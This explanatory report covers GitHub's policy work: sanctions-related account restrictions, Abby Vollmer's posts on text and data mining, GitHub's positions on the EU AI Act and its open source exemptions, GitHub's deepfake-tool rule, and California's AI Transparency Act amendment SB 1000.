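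US sanctions restrict the services that American companies can provide in certain places without permission from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). In July 2019, GitHub began restricting accounts in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. *GitHub restricts developer accounts based in Iran, Crimea, and other countries* reported that a developer in Crimea lost access to his private repositories. Another developer, in Iran, wrote publicly about the restriction of his account. According to *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*, Shahin Sorkh, an Iranian student and developer, had a widely read post about working in Iran that disappeared five days later because he had hosted it on GitHub.

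GitHub usually prefers narrow restrictions, but sanctions rules required it to restrict the user's account and not just a particular project. It identified people partly by their internet addresses and payment history, which could also catch travellers. In 2020, GitHub approved 2,122 of 2,500 user appeals, often because the person had left the region or GitHub had flagged the account by mistake. The high approval rate suggests that the screening caught many people whom GitHub could legally serve, though it doesn't account for those who never appealed.

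In January 2021, GitHub announced that OFAC had granted it a licence to offer all its services to developers in Iran. The company had worked with the office on this since 2019. In the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021), the internet security expert Amir Rashidi explained that companies that fear breaking sanctions withhold their services from Iranians, who then have to rely on domestic tools that the authorities censor and monitor. This is especially dangerous for activists and dissidents. OFAC already had a general licence for some communications services, but the centre saw GitHub's need for a separate licence as evidence that the general one had shortcomings.

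No known public source shows that Vollmer helped obtain the licence. Vollmer signed the transparency report that first published the sanctions appeals and that called the licence "a major victory for global code collaboration". They also signed GitHub's *2021 Transparency Report* (2021), which counted 591 more appeals in the first half of that year, 455 of them from Crimea. GitHub was then seeking similar permission for Crimea and Syria, and was still seeking it when a later version of its data notes, *Appeals and other reinstatements*, added the separatist regions of Donetsk and Luhansk to the list of sanctioned places.

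## How did AI regulation enter the work of Vollmer and GitHub's policy team?

Vollmer has no known post, quotation, panel appearance or official submission on the European Union's AI Act or any other AI law. GitHub has taken detailed positions on AI laws, but Vollmer's colleagues presented them, so they are not evidence of Vollmer's own views. Vollmer did write about AI in four posts on the EU Copyright Directive in 2018 and 2019.

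### Vollmer's posts on text and data mining

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections of material. The software usually has to copy the material first, which copyright law may forbid. Training an AI model raises the same problem.

The draft Directive's exception for mining covered only research organisations with scientific, non-profit purposes. In GitHub's *EU policymakers respond to developers on upload filters* (2018), Vollmer called mining "critical to AI and machine learning" and warned that such a narrow exception would undermine the EU's efforts to promote AI. Vollmer added that US law considers mining fair use, which means it needs no permission. This was a simplification, since the leading US cases at the time were about searchable collections of books, not generative AI.

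In September 2018, Parliament voted for a broader exception that each country could choose to adopt. Vollmer explained on GitHub's blog that developers might still need licences to mine content for AI, depending on the country. Vollmer wrote for GitHub again a month later, asking for the broader exception to be mandatory so that European developers could keep up with those in countries that didn't require licences.

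Negotiators agreed to the exception in February 2019, but let rights holders opt out. In GitHub's post about the agreement, Vollmer welcomed the exception and mentioned the opt-out without criticising it.

The exception became more valuable to GitHub itself when the company launched Copilot in 2021, an AI programming assistant trained partly on public code on GitHub. Nothing in Vollmer's posts suggests that she had such a product in mind.

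### GitHub's requests on the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. GitHub set out its requests in *EU AI Act*, an unsigned position paper dated 20 October 2022.

GitHub divided an AI product into six layers of software, from the infrastructure used in training to the interface a person sees. The model, a file produced by training an algorithm on data, is one of these layers. GitHub argued that no single layer is an AI system and that the Act should apply when someone puts a complete system into service.

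Suppose a student in Ghent publishes a model that scores CVs, and a recruitment company builds it into a product that ranks applicants. GitHub wanted the company to have the legal duties, not the student or the site that hosted the model. It made five recommendations:

1. Code and models that cannot produce outputs directly are not AI systems.
2. Sites that host code and models are not "distributors" of AI systems.
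3. The exemption for research and development includes sharing open source code and models.
4. The rules for general-purpose AI do not reach models that someone will still fine-tune, which means training them further on additional data.
5. The Act covers open source AI once someone puts it into service in a high-risk system or supplies it for payment, including payment for technical support.

The second request mattered most to GitHub as a business. The draft defined a distributor as anyone in the supply chain who made an AI system available in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. GitHub lets people download public code for free, so it could have fit the definition. GitHub compared itself to a logistics company that carries components between businesses.

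GitHub argued that a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was enough for general-purpose AI. The directive would have made it easier for injured people to prove that an AI provider's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

GitHub's request about hosting sites resembles the exclusion it had won from the Copyright Directive. The 2022 paper uses almost the same phrase, "open source software development and sharing platforms". It also borrows wording that Axel Voss, the member of Parliament who had led the work on the Copyright Directive, was considering for the AI Act. GitHub probably reused an approach that had worked, although the paper doesn't cite the copyright exclusion. Nothing in the paper shows that Vollmer helped write it.

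### The people who argued for it

Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, argued for exempting open source developers in a Brussels speech, published as GitHub's *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023). That April, in the *Coalition letter on Open Source AIA* (2023), GitHub, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, OpenForum Europe and others asked legislators for a clearer exemption so that open collaboration on AI could continue in the EU.

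Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June. The next month, Shelley McKinley, GitHub's Chief Legal Officer, responded in *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence* (2023), arguing that compliance is the job of those who build open source components into applications.

Later in July, GitHub and its partners published a joint policy paper, which GitHub introduced in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023). Peter Cihon of GitHub's policy team told Tech Brew (2023) that the paper was meant to improve Parliament's draft, which already had a partial exemption for open source. One recommendation was to state that sharing components on an open repository is not a "commercial activity".

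The following year, it was still McKinley who discussed the AI Act and a California AI safety bill with Tech Brew (2024). In Germany, GitHub's entry in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists only one lobbyist, Felix Reda, who opposed upload filters as a member of the European Parliament. The entry describes open source AI as a particular focus of the work. Vollmer may have advised on any of this internally, but GitHub's *Abby Vollmer* page doesn't mention AI.

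### The final Act

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. GitHub got much of what it wanted for ordinary open source components, but less for general-purpose models.

| GitHub's request in 2022 | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Code and models are not AI systems on their own | Recital 97 agrees about models, but the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Hosting sites are not distributors | No explicit exclusion for hosting sites |
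| Sharing code and models counts as exempt research | Article 2 exempts research and development before release, but doesn't mention sharing |
| General-purpose rules do not reach models awaiting fine-tuning | The rules apply to these models, with lighter duties for many open source ones |
| The Act covers open source AI in high-risk systems or supplied for payment | Article 2(12) exempts open source systems, except high-risk systems, prohibited uses and systems with transparency duties |

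A distributor is someone who makes an AI *system* available, so a site that hosts only models doesn't fit the definition. This limits how much the lack of an exclusion for hosting sites affects GitHub.

The Act's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, also come close to the coalition's request about repositories. Under Recital 103, putting AI components on an open repository is not in itself "monetisation". This is narrower than saying it isn't commercial activity, but it means a developer doesn't lose the open source exemptions just for publishing a free model on GitHub. The exemptions don't cover components that someone sells or supports for a fee.

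Suppliers of open source components also don't need the written agreement that the Act otherwise requires between suppliers and makers of high-risk systems. This exemption is close to GitHub's request that open source developers have no duty to assist those makers. It again doesn't cover general-purpose models.

The Act exempts developers of open source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation if they publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information about its design and use. They must still summarise their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, including the opt-out from mining that Vollmer described in 2019. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

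The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. Addleshaw Goddard's (2026) list of the main changes includes none on open source, though it could omit a minor one. The high-risk rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*. The recruitment company in the example would therefore have until December 2027 to comply.

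Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also added new prohibited categories of AI. Addleshaw Goddard lists a ban on explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The open source exemption doesn't cover prohibited uses, so developers can't avoid this ban by releasing their software under an open source licence.

### The risk of publishing a capable model

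GitHub's argument is strongest when regulators can find whoever deploys the model, as with the recruitment company, which has an address, customers and a product it can withdraw. But someone who downloads a model to write malware or make fake nude images may be anonymous and is unlikely to follow the AI Act. The developer can't recall copies, and users can often remove a model's safeguards by training it further, so the decision whether to publish may be the last chance to prevent harm from this kind of misuse.

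The distinction between a model and a working system is also weak, because a model can't produce outputs by itself but the software that runs it is often free too. In the Brussels speech, Dohmke praised open source developers for making the image generator Stable Diffusion run on a phone, and said it could be "spun up in seconds right on GitHub".

GitHub and its partners partly accepted the objection. In their April 2023 letter, they wrote that the risks of general-purpose AI "warrant careful regulatory scrutiny", and argued that open source helps people outside the large AI companies provide that scrutiny. Six months earlier, GitHub had said the liability proposal was enough for these models. ChatGPT came out between the two statements, which may explain the change in emphasis.

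The US government asked about the same problem in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) sought comments on models with public weights. GitHub's *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* (2024) emphasised the benefits of open source AI, by which the company meant the code and other components as well as the weights. The NTIA's report that July recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting public weights immediately. This supported GitHub's view of the models available in 2024, but the case for restrictions grows as models become more capable. The EU's treatment of systemic-risk models is a reasonable response, although it relies partly on the amount of computing used in training, which is only a rough measure of danger.

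GitHub also had money at stake. A distributor of high-risk systems must check that each one has the required safety marking and documents, which would be expensive for a site with hundreds of millions of projects. A healthy supply of open source software also helps attract programmers to GitHub's paid products, including Copilot.

GitHub replied that it was representing developers, many of whom are volunteers. Its 2022 paper also proposed limits so that companies couldn't escape regulation just by making their systems open source. Copilot would not have qualified for the exemption, because customers pay for it. The coalition also included EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, so its arguments weren't only those of hosting companies.

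### The rule on deepfake tools

AI also became a content moderation problem for GitHub. In April 2024, Jesse Geraci of GitHub proposed a rule on software for making deepfakes. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* cited the company's concerns about election disinformation and sexual images made without the subject's consent. The rule would ban any project that was built to use AI for either purpose, or that encouraged or hinted at doing so.

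The proposal followed GitHub's approach to malware, which allows security research. It would allow general face-editing programs even if some people misused them, but not programs advertised for undressing people in photographs. GitHub took comments until 20 May and then put the rule into effect.

GitHub also told the owner of one project that it hoped the code would stay public "with a few modifications". The company expected projects not to link to sites that distribute non-consensual intimate images. The owner could keep the code online by changing the material around it, as youtube-dl's maintainers had done when they replaced links to music videos. Such a change reduces how much the project promotes abuse, but the program can still be used for abuse just as easily.

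By May 2026 the rule also named large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. GitHub's list of prohibited purposes no longer included disinformation, and had three entries: child sexual abuse material, violent extremist content and non-consensual intimate images. GitHub considers a project's context, including how its owner has configured and marketed it.

Like GitHub's position on the AI Act, the rule is based on the purpose of a developer's project, not on everything a user might do with it. Both have the same weakness, because a powerful general model can be dangerous even if nobody markets it for harm.

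Vollmer may have worked on this rule, but no known public source says so. Tucker included it in her 2025 FOSDEM talk, and the GitHub slides listed AI developer tools and model hosting as "new frontiers" for moderation.

### California's AI Transparency Act

In June 2026, Tucker wrote GitHub's post on California's AI Transparency Act, which requires companies to embed origin information in AI-generated images, video and audio. The state was considering an amendment, SB 1000, whose draft required a developer to end the licence of anyone who altered its AI system so that the system no longer complied.

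GitHub joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in asking for changes. They argued that open source licences are permanent, which is why programmers can safely build on each other's code. The law already covered people who modify and deploy AI systems, so the coalition thought the original developer should only have to explain good practice in the documentation, as under an EU code of practice.

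The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, disagreed. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) accused the coalition of protecting its profits and pointed out that GitHub hadn't named a single AI system that the law would harm. In his view, none of the widely used systems was open source anyway. He also argued that permissive licences such as MIT let distributors add terms, and that the GPL, which requires modified versions to stay open, already ends if someone breaks its conditions.

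Kühn was right that open source licences can end, but the practical problem remained. By his own reading, if the law and the GPL conflicted, everyone in the chain would have to stop distributing the software. Adding a restriction on how people modify the program to an MIT licence would also make the result hard to call open source. His point about existing systems is more debatable. Black Forest Labs had released one image model under an open source licence in 2024, but without its training data, so some free software advocates would not count it.

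California enacted SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and CalMatters (2026) records it as Chapter 861 of that year's laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a developer who learns that a licensee isn't complying can now send a notice instead of ending the licence. The developer has 72 hours to do either. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the developer must report the licensee to the state's attorney general. Developers don't have to monitor what licensees do.

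This solved the coalition's main problem, but it requires more than a note in the documentation. SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers small developers whose AI systems are publicly accessible in California. Under a separate 2025 amendment, sites that host generative AI systems are due to take on new duties in January 2027. GitHub may therefore have to do some of the checking in California that it had asked the EU not to require of hosting sites.
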